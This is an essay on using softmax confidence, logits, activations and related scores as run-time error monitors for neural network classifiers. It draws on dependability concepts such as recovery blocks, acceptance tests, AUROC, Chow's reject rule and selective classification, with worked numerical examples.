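# Confidence values, logits and activations as run-time error signals in neural networks, and what they mean for dependability

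## Why neural networks lack an acceptance test

An error signal indicates, while a system is running, that a particular output is probably wrong and that the rest of the system should not use it as it stands. Conventional fault-tolerant software gets this signal from an acceptance test, a check that a programmer writes from the component's specification. Neural networks learn their behaviour from examples, and people mostly use them for tasks that nobody knows how to specify, such as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, so programmers have no specification from which to write the test. Engineers therefore use numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer, such as a confidence value, and treat an unusual number as a sign of error. Dependability researchers, who study when people are justified in relying on a computing system, disagree about how far such a number can replace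 an acceptance test.

### Faults, errors and the recovery block

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. If a programmer types a plus instead of a minus in the routine that computes a car's braking distance, that mistake is a fault, the cause of an error. It can lie dormant for years, until driving conditions lead the routine to run that line. The routine then produces a wrong distance, which is an error, a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the system's service departs from correct service, such as the car braking too late. Many errors never lead to a failure, because nothing uses the wrong value or because something catches it first. Fault tolerance means designing the system to catch errors before they lead to a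 failure.

Whether a wrong classification is an error or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. It is a failure of the network taken alone, but in a car that uses the network it is an internal error, which can still be stopped before the car itself fails.

Neural networks fit this scheme a little awkwardly. *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) points out that software engineers traditionally trace faults to design mistakes, whereas a learned model is a statistical approximation that will be wrong some of the time even if its developers made no mistakes. A classifier that is right 99 times in 100 need not contain a bug that explains the remaining errors. More training may reduce these errors but won't eliminate them, so the surrounding system has to handle them in operation.

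For ordinary software, one classic way of doing so is the recovery block. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA on flight-control programs, describes how it runs:

1. The program enters the block. From here on, the system saves the old value of every outside variable just before the block first changes it.
2. The primary module does the work.
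3. The acceptance test, a logical expression that comes out true or false, checks the result. If it comes out true, the program continues after the block.
4. If it comes out false, or if the module crashed or ran out of time, the system restores the saved state and runs an alternate module, which does the same job in some other and preferably simpler way. The same test then checks the new result. When no alternates remain, the whole block has failed, and any larger block around it must recover.

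Melliar-Smith's example is a sorting program whose acceptance test checks that the list is in order and that the sum of the items is unchanged. This takes less computation than checking that the output contains exactly the original items, but a faulty routine that turned the list 5, 1 into 3, 3 would pass. The technique does not require the test to establish full correctness, and the designer decides how rigorous to make it. A test can also reject a good result. Melliar-Smith notes that needless rejections will show up in a log of rejections, while wrong results that passed the test are harder to find.

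A short calculation in the same report shows how much the quality of the test matters. Let *f* be the small probability that a module produces an error, and *g* the probability that the test misses an error. The probability that a wrong result gets out of a single block is roughly *f* × *g*. If a module produces one error in a thousand runs and the test misses one error in ten, a wrong result gets out about once in ten thousand runs. With two or more modules to choose from, the approximation doesn't depend on the number of alternates, so adding spares does little to reduce undetected errors, and the designer has to improve *g*. The calculation also assumes that the modules and the test fail independently of each other, which Melliar-Smith considered the most doubtful assumption of the whole approach. Another assumption, easier to overlook because testing and formal proof share it, is that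 somebody has a correct specification.

### What a checkable specification requires

The sorting test works because a few lines of code can establish from the output alone that a list is in order. Pedestrian recognition has no known property that can be checked so easily. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) take up the question "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But so is a person in a wheelchair, or one whose head is hidden behind a sign, so this rule is incomplete. A program also can't check it, because it would have to find the legs and torso in an array of pixels, and nobody has a complete definition of a leg in terms of pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. An acceptance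 test based on the rule would need a recogniser of the same doubtful kind as the one being tested.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot serve as a specification, and I think most software engineers would agree. A specification constrains every possible input, including those nobody has thought of, while a training set covers a finite number of cases and may not represent the rest. Salay and Czarnecki also reviewed the methods that ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, recommends for verifying and testing software. Weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each, only about half still apply without a specification, and that figure is for software whose inner workings people can read.

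Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. In the laboratory, people fill this role by labelling images by hand, but there are no labels in operation. In *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* (2020), Guerriero tried replacing the labels with a majority vote among three networks, using handwritten digits. The network under test was right about 98.6% of the time according to the vote but 96% according to the true labels, because the vote accepted some wrong answers.

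Partial tests are still possible and useful. Myllyaho and colleagues cite an electric vehicle whose software caps the speed and steering angle regardless of the learned controller's output, and they class such output checks as acceptance tests. Guerriero gives a rule that the output is a failure if the proximity alarm is on and the speed is above 0.1 km/h. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that an object at least eight feet tall is highly likely not to be a pedestrian. Such rules seldom raise false alarms if their assumptions hold, but they miss errors they don't cover, such as a steering angle that is well within its limits but points the vehicle at a person.

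Sometimes engineers can also change the requirement. Radar, laser ranging and conventional code can satisfy "detect obstacles within 10 metres", and a car that stops for every obstacle will stop for pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki recommend ordinary programming wherever this works. It doesn't work when the car needs to know which of two obstacles is the person. A second, independent source of the same information, which traditional safety monitors often rely on, would help in that case. For complex vision tasks, however, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, see no straightforward way to get that information without a deep network.

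### From weights to a confidence value

Engineers use a number from the network in place of the test. One design in Salay and Czarnecki's catalogue is structured like a recovery block. A trained classifier is the primary module, and if its confidence is low, a cruder but safer rule takes over and treats anything under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. Low confidence triggers the switch, as a failed acceptance test did in the sorting program, but the design never checks the classifier's output against a specification.

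Discussions of such designs often call these numbers "parameters", and the word has two senses that are easy to run together. Strictly, a parameter is a weight or a bias, a number that training fixes and that stays the same from one input to the next. Loosely, people also use it for the values that the network computes afresh for each input. Guerriero, for example, lists the system's "internal parameter values" among the sources from which one might infer that an output is wrong; what the experiment in that paper actually uses is the set of output probabilities for each image. The difference matters here. An intact weight has the same value when the network is right as when it is wrong, so reading it cannot tell the two cases apart. Only a value computed for the particular input can do that. (A weight that has *changed* since training is another matter, and a sign of damaged memory.)

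A camera image enters the network as a long list of pixel values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds its bias and usually applies a simple function to the total, for instance replacing negative totals by zero. The result is the unit's activation. For example, a unit with inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 would have an activation of 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, through perhaps dozens of layers, until the last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The logits for this image might be 4 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for lamp post.

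The softmax function turns logits into positive proportions that sum to one. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of answer *i*. Here exp(4) is about 54.6, exp(2) about 7.4 and exp(1) about 2.7, which makes 64.7 in total. The proportions are therefore about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network's answer is "pedestrian", and its softmax confidence, the largest of the proportions, is 0.84.

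This arithmetic does not use the true answer. The sorting test compared a result with a requirement, whereas the 0.84 comes from comparing three scores with one another. Those scores come from the same weights as the answer, so the test lacks the independence from the module that concerned Melliar-Smith. If the network has learned to recognise cyclists incorrectly, that error affects both the answer and the confidence value. The confidence value may still be useful, because it may well be lower, on the whole, when the network is wrong. Whether it is lower has to be measured, and the measurement depends on which errors one hopes to catch.

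### What the alarm is supposed to catch

A monitor is the component that computes an error signal and compares it with a threshold. If the signal is on the wrong side of the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the system withholds the output, which is called a rejection. People have built monitors with at least three different targets.

The most direct target is a wrong answer on an ordinary input. For example, a network may confuse a cyclist with a pedestrian even though the image is like those it was trained on and the hardware is working. Such errors are normal, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that classifiers are rarely perfect even on their training data.

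Much of the literature focuses instead on detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Its concern is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs met in operation and those used for training and testing. For example, there may be snow where there had only been sun, or an animal whose species is not among the possible answers. The rationale is that networks do well on data like their training data and worse on other data, so detecting unfamiliar inputs will also detect errors.

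Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a rather poor way to detect errors. They took a standard image classifier and distorted the brightness of its test images in steps. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at successive levels of distortion. There is no obvious step at which the images become unfamiliar, and the network still classifies more than a third of them correctly at the strongest distortion. A monitor that rejected every unfamiliar image would discard those correct answers, while still accepting the network's errors on ordinary images. An unfamiliar image is certain to be misclassified only when its true class is missing from the network's list of possible answers.

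Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should score monitors on whether they reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones, not on whether they detect unfamiliar inputs. I see little reason to object where labelled data exist, because the direct score is then as easy to compute as the indirect one. The dispute is more about scoring than technique. The same detector can be presented in one paper as detecting unfamiliar inputs and in another as detecting errors, and good results on the first task do not guarantee good results on the second.

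Run-time checks can separately target corrupted computation, in which a stray particle or a failing memory cell flips a bit in a weight or an activation. This can change the network's answer even when the input image is ordinary, so checking the input cannot reveal the corruption. The answer may also still be correct, because a corrupted activation is an error in the sense of Avižienis and colleagues, and like many errors it may never reach the output. A check can therefore correctly detect a hardware fault and still reject a correct classification.

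### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a network classifies 10,000 inputs and gets 200 wrong. A monitor flags 80% of the wrong outputs (its detection rate) and 5% of the correct ones (its false alarm rate).

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rejected | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Let through | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The monitor misses 40 errors, and the share of wrong answers among accepted outputs falls from 2% to about 0.4%. It rejects 650 outputs, of which only 160, or about a quarter, are real errors. The other 490 are false alarms. They outnumber the real errors, even though the false alarm rate is only 5%, because there are far more correct outputs than wrong ones. The acceptance rate, the share of all outputs that get through, is 93.5%.

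Guérin and colleagues observe that missed errors reduce safety, while false alarms reduce availability, the system's readiness to deliver correct service. Which is worse depends on what happens after a rejection. A photo service can withhold a caption with little harm, but losing an aircraft's runway detector 650 times in 10,000 images creates a new problem. A stricter threshold would catch some of the 40 missed errors but add to the 490 false alarms.

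Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so researchers often summarize them all with a single figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC is the probability that the monitor's signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong output as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. In the example, it is the share of the 200 × 9,800 pairs of wrong and correct outputs that the signal puts in the right order. A signal unrelated to error scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

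A high AUROC is easy to overinterpret because it does not depend on how common errors are, whereas the share of rejections that are false alarms does. If the network improves until only 20 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, the monitor catches 16 errors and raises 499 false alarms. About 3% of its rejections are then real errors, down from a quarter. The AUROC also does not identify the threshold that a given system will use, or show how many errors get past it.

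### Run-time checks in practice around 2021

There is little evidence about what working engineers do with this. A useful but small study by Myllyaho and colleagues draws on interviews with five experienced software architects at Finnish companies, whose backgrounds include banking, media and telecommunications. The interviews took place in October 2020 and the paper dates from 2021, so it describes practice before large language models were in wide use.

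The respondents were most familiar with statistical checks. All five mentioned monitoring the distribution of inputs over time, which was not on the researchers' list, and they often mentioned monitoring outputs too. If a loan system that used to approve half of all applications suddenly approves every one, something is wrong. Such checks can reveal that a model is becoming outdated, but they do not identify which individual output is wrong. For single outputs, the respondents relied on hard limits, such as no negative ages and no two passengers in one seat. They warned against adding too many, since a tightly restricted model can only return what its makers already expected. Checks on the input were rare, and only one respondent had tested inputs for novelty, mainly to collect new training data. The respondents were interested in using another model to judge how trustworthy an output was,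 but somebody would have to validate that model too, and training it requires known errors.

The researchers had also proposed monitoring activations and raising an alarm when a unit that has always produced small numbers suddenly produces a large one. Only one of the five respondents had knowingly used anything like this, though another had once improvised a visualisation of a model's inner workings. The respondent with experience found the method labour-intensive because it requires knowledge of the model's structure and access to single units, which the finished software often does not provide. The meaning of an alarm was also in doubt, because a surprising activation shows that the situation is exceptional but not why. The explanation might just be that the model is larger than it needs to be. Myllyaho and colleagues thought the idea had potential but drew no conclusions about it from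 their data.

Five interviews can show only that these practitioners had barely encountered the method, not that it fails. The doubt about meaning has outlasted the lack of experience. In 2026, Dario and colleagues still describe rules on neuron values as "opaque and uninformative" from the standpoint of system safety, and they present monitors that learn statistical patterns from data as the field's response.

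## Error signals computed from the output layer

The output layer of a classifier is the easiest place to look for an error signal. Each time the network runs, this layer produces one number per class, and reading these numbers doesn't require the access to individual hidden units that makes activation monitoring laborious. The scores that engineers compute from these numbers differ in how many of them they use.

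### Six scores from the same logits

In the pedestrian example, the softmax function turned the logits 4, 2 and 1 into 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The table gives the common scores for those logits and for the same logits with 10 added to each.

| Score | Formula | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 14, 12, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | largest *p*ᵢ | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Softmax margin | largest *p*ᵢ minus second largest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
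| Logit margin | largest *z*ᵢ minus second largest | 2 | 2 |
| Entropy | −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Maximum logit | largest *z*ᵢ | 4 | 14 |
| Energy score | ln Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ) | 4.17 | 14.17 |

A low value is suspicious in every row except entropy, where a high value is. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its proportions over the answers. It is the sum of each proportion times its natural logarithm, with the sign changed, which here gives 0.14 + 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.52. It would be 0 if one answer had a proportion of 1, and about 1.10 if all three answers had equal proportions. The energy score is the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by, and that total is 64.7 here. Many papers put a minus sign in front of the score, so that a high value is suspicious.

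Softmax confidence, softmax margin and entropy rank all outputs in the same order when there are only two possible answers, but they can rank them differently when there are three or more. For example, an output with softmax values of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has the same softmax confidence as one with 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The first is more suspect by margin because its margin is smaller (0.01 against 0.25), while the second is more suspect by entropy because its entropy is higher (1.04 against 0.74).

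Adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Softmax confidence therefore discards the overall level of the logits, while the maximum logit and the energy score keep it. For example, logits of 11, 9 and 8 give a confidence of 0.84, and so do logits of 1, −1 and −2, although the evidence for every answer is weaker. An unfamiliar image might produce the second pattern, and researchers developed the maximum logit and energy scores mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) lists both scores, along with entropy, as methods borrowed from that literature. Softmax confidence would also stay the same if a memory fault shifted all the logits by the same amount.

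Temperature scaling divides each logit by a constant *T* before the softmax. Engineers choose *T* on labelled data so that the confidence values match the observed frequency of correct answers. With *T* = 2, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63. The answer stays the same, because dividing by a positive number can't change which logit is largest.

Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of outputs by confidence only when there are two possible answers. Papers often omit this restriction, as Kalita and Singh (2026) do in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* With three answers, logits of 1, 0 and −10 give a confidence of 0.73, and logits of 2, 0 and 0 give 0.79. At *T* = 2 the values are 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. A monitor that uses temperature scaling can therefore flag different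 outputs from one that doesn't, even if both flag the same number of outputs.

### How well softmax confidence separates right from wrong

The standard reference point is *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained ordinary classifiers and measured how well softmax confidence alone separated correctly classified test examples from misclassified ones. The AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 0.87 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes). It was 0.82 on film reviews labelled positive or negative by a simple classifier.

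The confidence values rank answers well, but they were misleading as probabilities. Wrong answers had an average confidence of 86% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to the digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%. A reader who took 86% as the chance of being right would trust answers that were all wrong. The signal works only because correct answers tend to have even higher values, so a monitor has to set its threshold in that higher range.

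Ten years on, softmax confidence still works well on data of this kind. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.923 for both softmax confidence and entropy. Combining the two gave 0.924, and adding a measure of distance inside the network lowered this to 0.881. This is a single training run by an independent researcher on one dataset, so the third decimal means little, but the result agrees with a broad comparison from 2023. According to *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025), that comparison found softmax confidence to be the best score across many datasets and architectures.

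### Choosing a threshold by cost

A system that ranks its answers by confidence still needs a threshold for rejecting them. The oldest method for setting one comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. If an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of *c*, and the top answer is right with probability *p*, then accepting the answer has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Chow's rule, as it is now known, is to accept the answer when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, that is, when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*.

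If five rejections are as bad as one error, *c* is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8, so the pedestrian prediction, at 0.84, is accepted. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on whether the probability is above the threshold. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so an error in the estimate matters only if it moves the estimate across 0.8.

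Setting the temperature to *T* = 2 lowers the confidence for the same image to 0.63, so the same rule rejects it, although neither the image nor the answer has changed. Chow's rule is optimal for the true probability, but a network supplies only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds help if, for example, a network's confidence is too high for cyclists but not for pedestrians.

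It is also difficult to judge how bad one outcome is relative to another. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of weighing a misclassification against disengaging a car's autopilot. They prefer to start from a target error rate.

### Choosing a threshold by a bound on the error rate

Selective classification is the name for this approach. The user specifies the highest acceptable error rate among accepted outputs and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv then runs as follows:

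1. Run the finished network on a labelled sample that played no part in training, and sort the outputs by confidence.
2. Put the threshold in the middle of the list, and count the accepted outputs and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound is the rate at which a sample with so few errors would turn up only with probability δ. (Because the procedure computes several bounds, each gets an equal share of δ.)
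4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more outputs. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, which takes 13 rounds for 5,000 examples.

The bound depends heavily on the number of labelled examples. If a sample contains 1,000 accepted outputs with no errors, and δ is 0.001, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.69%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy, using about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. For a target error rate of 1%, the monitor accepted 78.6% of the check images, with an error rate of 0.92%. For a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0%, with an error rate of 4.86%. These results on fresh images are good evidence that the thresholds worked, but the published guarantee is harder to accept. The figures for the 1% target imply about 31 errors among 3,900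 accepted images in the sample used to set the threshold. Even if the whole of δ = 0.001 is allotted to that one bound, the formula gives roughly 1.3%, whereas the paper reports 0.99%. If the true error rate were 0.99%, a sample with 31 or fewer errors would turn up about one time in eight, far more often than the one in 1,000 that δ allows.

According to Gogulapati, a bound of this type assumes that the labelled images and all future images are independent draws from one population, and that the network, the score and the list of candidate thresholds were fixed before anyone looked at the labels. If it starts to snow, new images no longer come from that population and the bound no longer applies. Even when the assumptions hold, the bound concerns an average over all accepted outputs. A pedestrian detector could meet a 1% bound and still misclassify most people in wheelchairs, provided that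 few of them appear in the population. The 95% or 99.9% attached to a bound is a probability over samples, so an unlucky sample can yield a threshold that is too lenient, and this can't be detected from the sample itself.

When labels are scarce, meeting a certified error target can require rejecting more images than necessary. With 1,000 labelled images and a target error rate of 5%, the entropy monitor in *ShiftGuard* accepted 84.8% of the test images, and only 2.05% of those were errors. It could have accepted more and stayed within the target, but 1,000 images were too few to establish that. With 250 images, no threshold for the monitor based on distance inside the network could be certified to meet the 5% target.

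### Learning a score from the network's own mistakes

Softmax confidence is high by construction because it is the largest of the class probabilities. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, proposed using the probability of the true class instead. If an image shows a cyclist and the network assigns 0.84 to "pedestrian", 0.11 to "cyclist" and 0.04 to a third class, the confidence is 0.84 but the true-class probability is 0.11.

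If the true answer's share of the total is more than half, the output is correct, because no other answer can have a larger share. If its share is less than 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of possible answers, the output is wrong, because some other answer must have a larger share. Between these two limits, the output may be correct or wrong.

The true class is unknown in operation, so Corbière and colleagues froze the classifier and trained a second, smaller network called ConfidNet to estimate the true-class probability. ConfidNet takes the activations just before the classifier's final layer, passes them through five layers and returns a number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between that number and the true-class probability on the training images. They then adjusted a copy of the classifier's earlier layers for ConfidNet's use, leaving the original classifier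 and its answers unchanged.

ConfidNet beat softmax confidence on all six combinations of network and dataset, though mostly by a small margin. The AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100. The gain looks larger in the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the rare errors. This area is roughly the share of flagged outputs that are real errors, averaged over all detection rates. It rose from 45% to 50% on CIFAR-10, and from 38% to 57% for a small network on MNIST. Since that share determines how many alarms are worth acting on, the improvement may matter more in use than it appears from the AUROC.

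A shortage of errors to learn from limits further improvement, because a network that has nearly memorised its training images makes few errors on them. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on held-out images, where errors are more frequent, but a tenth of the data contained too few of them, and the results got worse on most datasets. Training ConfidNet to predict only "right" or "wrong", instead of the true-class probability, also did worse on the two datasets where they report the comparison, probably because the true-class probability carries some information about every image and not only about the rare errors. The follow-up paper, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), reports that a larger ConfidNet doesn't help either.

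### Distance from a typical correct output

In *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) use the whole softmax output and need no further training. For each class, they average the softmax outputs of correct predictions. In operation, the monitor measures the straight-line distance between a new output and the average for the predicted class. If the average for pedestrians were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the output 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 would be about 0.17 away. Their strictest threshold for each class is the distance from the average to the nearest known wrong prediction of that class, so no known error lies closer.

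The tests used a small network on MNIST and a much larger vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with common thresholds from 0.8 down to 0.05. On MNIST, the ratio of correct to wrong predictions among accepted outputs rose from 64:1 to 632:1, while the acceptance rate fell from 100% to about 92%. On CIFAR-10, the ratio rose from 197:1 to 536:1, with almost 99% of outputs still accepted. The paper describes these as test results, but the figure caption refers to the training data, and the totals of 60,000 and 50,000 images match the training sets. The class averages were computed from the same images, so the ratios could well be lower on new images.

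It is also unclear how much the distance adds, because Sikar and colleagues don't compare it with softmax confidence. It probably adds little, because their class averages lie almost as far apart as softmax outputs can, so each average has a value close to 1 for its own class and close to 0 for the others. If these values were exactly 1 and 0, then with ten classes the distance would always be between 1.05 and 1.41 times the difference between 1 and the confidence. A distance threshold of 0.05 would then do nearly the same as a confidence threshold of about 0.96. With the strictest threshold, a single very confident error or wrong label in the training set can also shrink the accepted region for the whole class.

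Sikar and colleagues also gave the digit network images that weren't digits. The network can only answer with a digit, so every answer had to be wrong. At the 0.05 threshold, the monitor rejected 97% of photographs converted to the format of the digit images, but only 61% of handwritten letters. The accepted letters tended to look like digits, as a lower-case z looks like a 2.

### Running the network more than once

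All the scores so far come from one run, but Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times on the same input and measures how much the outputs vary. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so the outputs can differ between runs. The variation ratio is the share of runs that disagree with the most common answer. If 15 of 20 runs give "pedestrian" and five give "cyclist", the ratio is 0.25. Another option is to average the softmax outputs of all the runs and use the highest average as the confidence.

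An ensemble gets its variation from separate networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights. Their average output is often more accurate than the output of a single network. Twenty dropout runs take twenty times the computation of one, and an ensemble of twenty also needs twenty rounds of training and enough memory to store all twenty networks. Neither dropout nor an ensemble is an independent check, since networks that learned from the same images can all give the same wrong answer.

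Early evidence on dropout was mixed. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that it matched softmax confidence on the two CIFAR datasets but did much worse on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. When each method accepted 60% of the ImageNet pictures, the error rate among those accepted was 10% with softmax confidence and more than 20% with dropout. Corbière and colleagues found that dropout did slightly better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on street-view house numbers.

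Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, ran a broader comparison from a software engineering perspective. They tested eleven signals, three from single runs and four each from dropout and ensembles, on ordinary and artificially corrupted images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet. They tested no ensembles on ImageNet because they used ready-made networks for it. They set each threshold from false alarms alone, reasoning that nobody has a representative sample of the errors that will occur in operation. For example, they set thresholds so that the monitor flagged 10% of the correct outputs on a validation set. The table gives their results for plain softmax confidence at that 10% setting.

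| Images | Accuracy, all outputs | Accuracy, accepted outputs | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96% | 99% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 90% | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 81% | 97% | 75% |
| ImageNet | 74% | 84% | 79% |
| MNIST, corrupted | 74% | 96% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 82% | 89% | 81% |
| Traffic signs, corrupted | 79% | 97% | 70% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 50% | 75% | 54% |

Every monitor they tried kept or improved accuracy, and they conclude that using any of them is better than using none. The benefit is uneven, however. At about the same false alarm rate, the figures imply a detection rate of almost 90% for traffic signs but only a little over half for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A threshold can also become too strict when conditions change. On corrupted digits, the monitor caught more than nine in ten errors but also rejected nearly four in ten correct answers, although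 its threshold was meant to reject only one in ten. A system that relied on that network would lose over half of its outputs.

No signal was best in every case. Weiss and Tonella ranked the eleven signals by a score that weights accuracy and acceptance rate equally, and they recommend ensembles where there is enough computing power. Their averages support this for only one ensemble signal, the variation ratio, which had the best average rank at 3.9, followed by single-run softmax confidence at 5.1. The other three ensemble signals averaged between 6.2 and 7.8, mostly behind the dropout signals. About 20 runs or networks were enough for most signals, but the variation ratio can take only as many values as there are runs, so it needs more of them for a precise threshold. A system where safety matters more than availability would also need unequal weights, which might change the ranking.

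More recently, Kalita and Singh varied the input instead of the network. They changed each image slightly in six ways, such as rotating, blurring or brightening it, and scored how far the answer and its confidence stayed the same. Across 201 evaluations, this score did worse on average on clean images than softmax confidence from a single run, in every family of networks. For one common type of network, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times the computation.

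A change to the image can alter the answer only if it moves the logits by at least the logit margin divided by √2. For the pedestrian, whose margin is 2, the logits must move by at least 1.41. Whether an answer flips therefore depends largely on the margin, which is known from the first run. It also depends on how far the logits move, but among images with similar margins, that distance hardly predicted errors (AUROC 0.515).

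*RAT* (2025) reports that a related signal, the size of the smallest change to the image that would alter the answer, beat softmax confidence on many benchmarks. This may be compatible with the weaker results for rotation and blurring, since those are harmless changes chosen in advance, while *RAT* searches for the most damaging change.

Kalita and Singh did find repeated runs useful when something had distorted the confidence itself. Consistency ranked errors better than the margin did on images with added noise, but not on those with other kinds of distortion. The clearest case was deliberate attack, where someone changes each pixel too slightly to notice to force a wrong answer. Consistency separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Softmax confidence scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attacked images tended to have higher confidence. An attacker who accounts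 for the consistency check can evade it, but then succeeds much less often in changing the answer.

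## What a confidence value says about the chance of error

A monitor that compares confidence values with a threshold uses them only to rank outputs. People often also read them as probabilities, taking a softmax confidence of 0.84 to mean that the answer has a 16% chance of being wrong. This reading is mathematically justified under certain conditions, but trained networks only partly meet them.

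### Why confidence could be a probability

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy loss. The loss on one training image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the proportion the network gives to the true answer. This loss is 0.17 if *p* is 0.84 and 2.21 if *p* is 0.11, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 0.

Suppose that a certain kind of blurred shape at dusk is a pedestrian 70% of the time and a cyclist the other 30%. If the network gives "pedestrian" a proportion of *q*, its average loss over many such images is

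−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

The expected loss is 0.69 for *q* = 0.5, 0.61 for *q* = 0.7 and 0.76 for *q* = 0.9. The minimum is at exactly 0.7, where the slope, −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), is zero. Giving 0.9 instead would reduce the loss on the pedestrians by less than it increased the loss on the cyclists. For any number of answers, the expected loss is lowest when the proportions equal the true probabilities. For this reason, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes softmax as the correct function for turning a classifier's logits into estimated probabilities.

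Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of monitors for systems that interpret sensor data, are more sceptical. They call softmax "merely a normalization technique" and note that it often yields overconfident predictions. The two views are compatible. The softmax formula turns any scores into proportions, even those of an untrained network, and only training can make the proportions match real frequencies. For training to do that, several conditions have to hold:

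- **Enough data.** The argument concerns the average loss over all the images that the network could meet, but training uses a finite sample. Most images occur in it once, with one label, so the loss on the sample is lowest when the network gives that label a proportion of 1. A network that can memorise its training images may come close to doing so, even for ambiguous shapes at dusk.
- **A flexible model.** The network must be able to represent the true probabilities. This pulls against the need for data, since a more flexible network can also memorise more.
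- **Successful optimisation.** Training must get close to the minimum.
- **Unchanged inputs.** The images met in operation must come from the same population as the training images, with the same mix of classes.

A confidence value that is right for the training data can be wrong where the mix of classes is different. Suppose that half the training images show pedestrians and half show cyclists, and that the network correctly gives one image 0.8 for "pedestrian", which is odds of 4 to 1. On a path where cyclists are nine times as common as pedestrians, the odds for the same image are 4 to 9, so the true probability is 0.31, but the network still gives 0.8 because its weights haven't changed.

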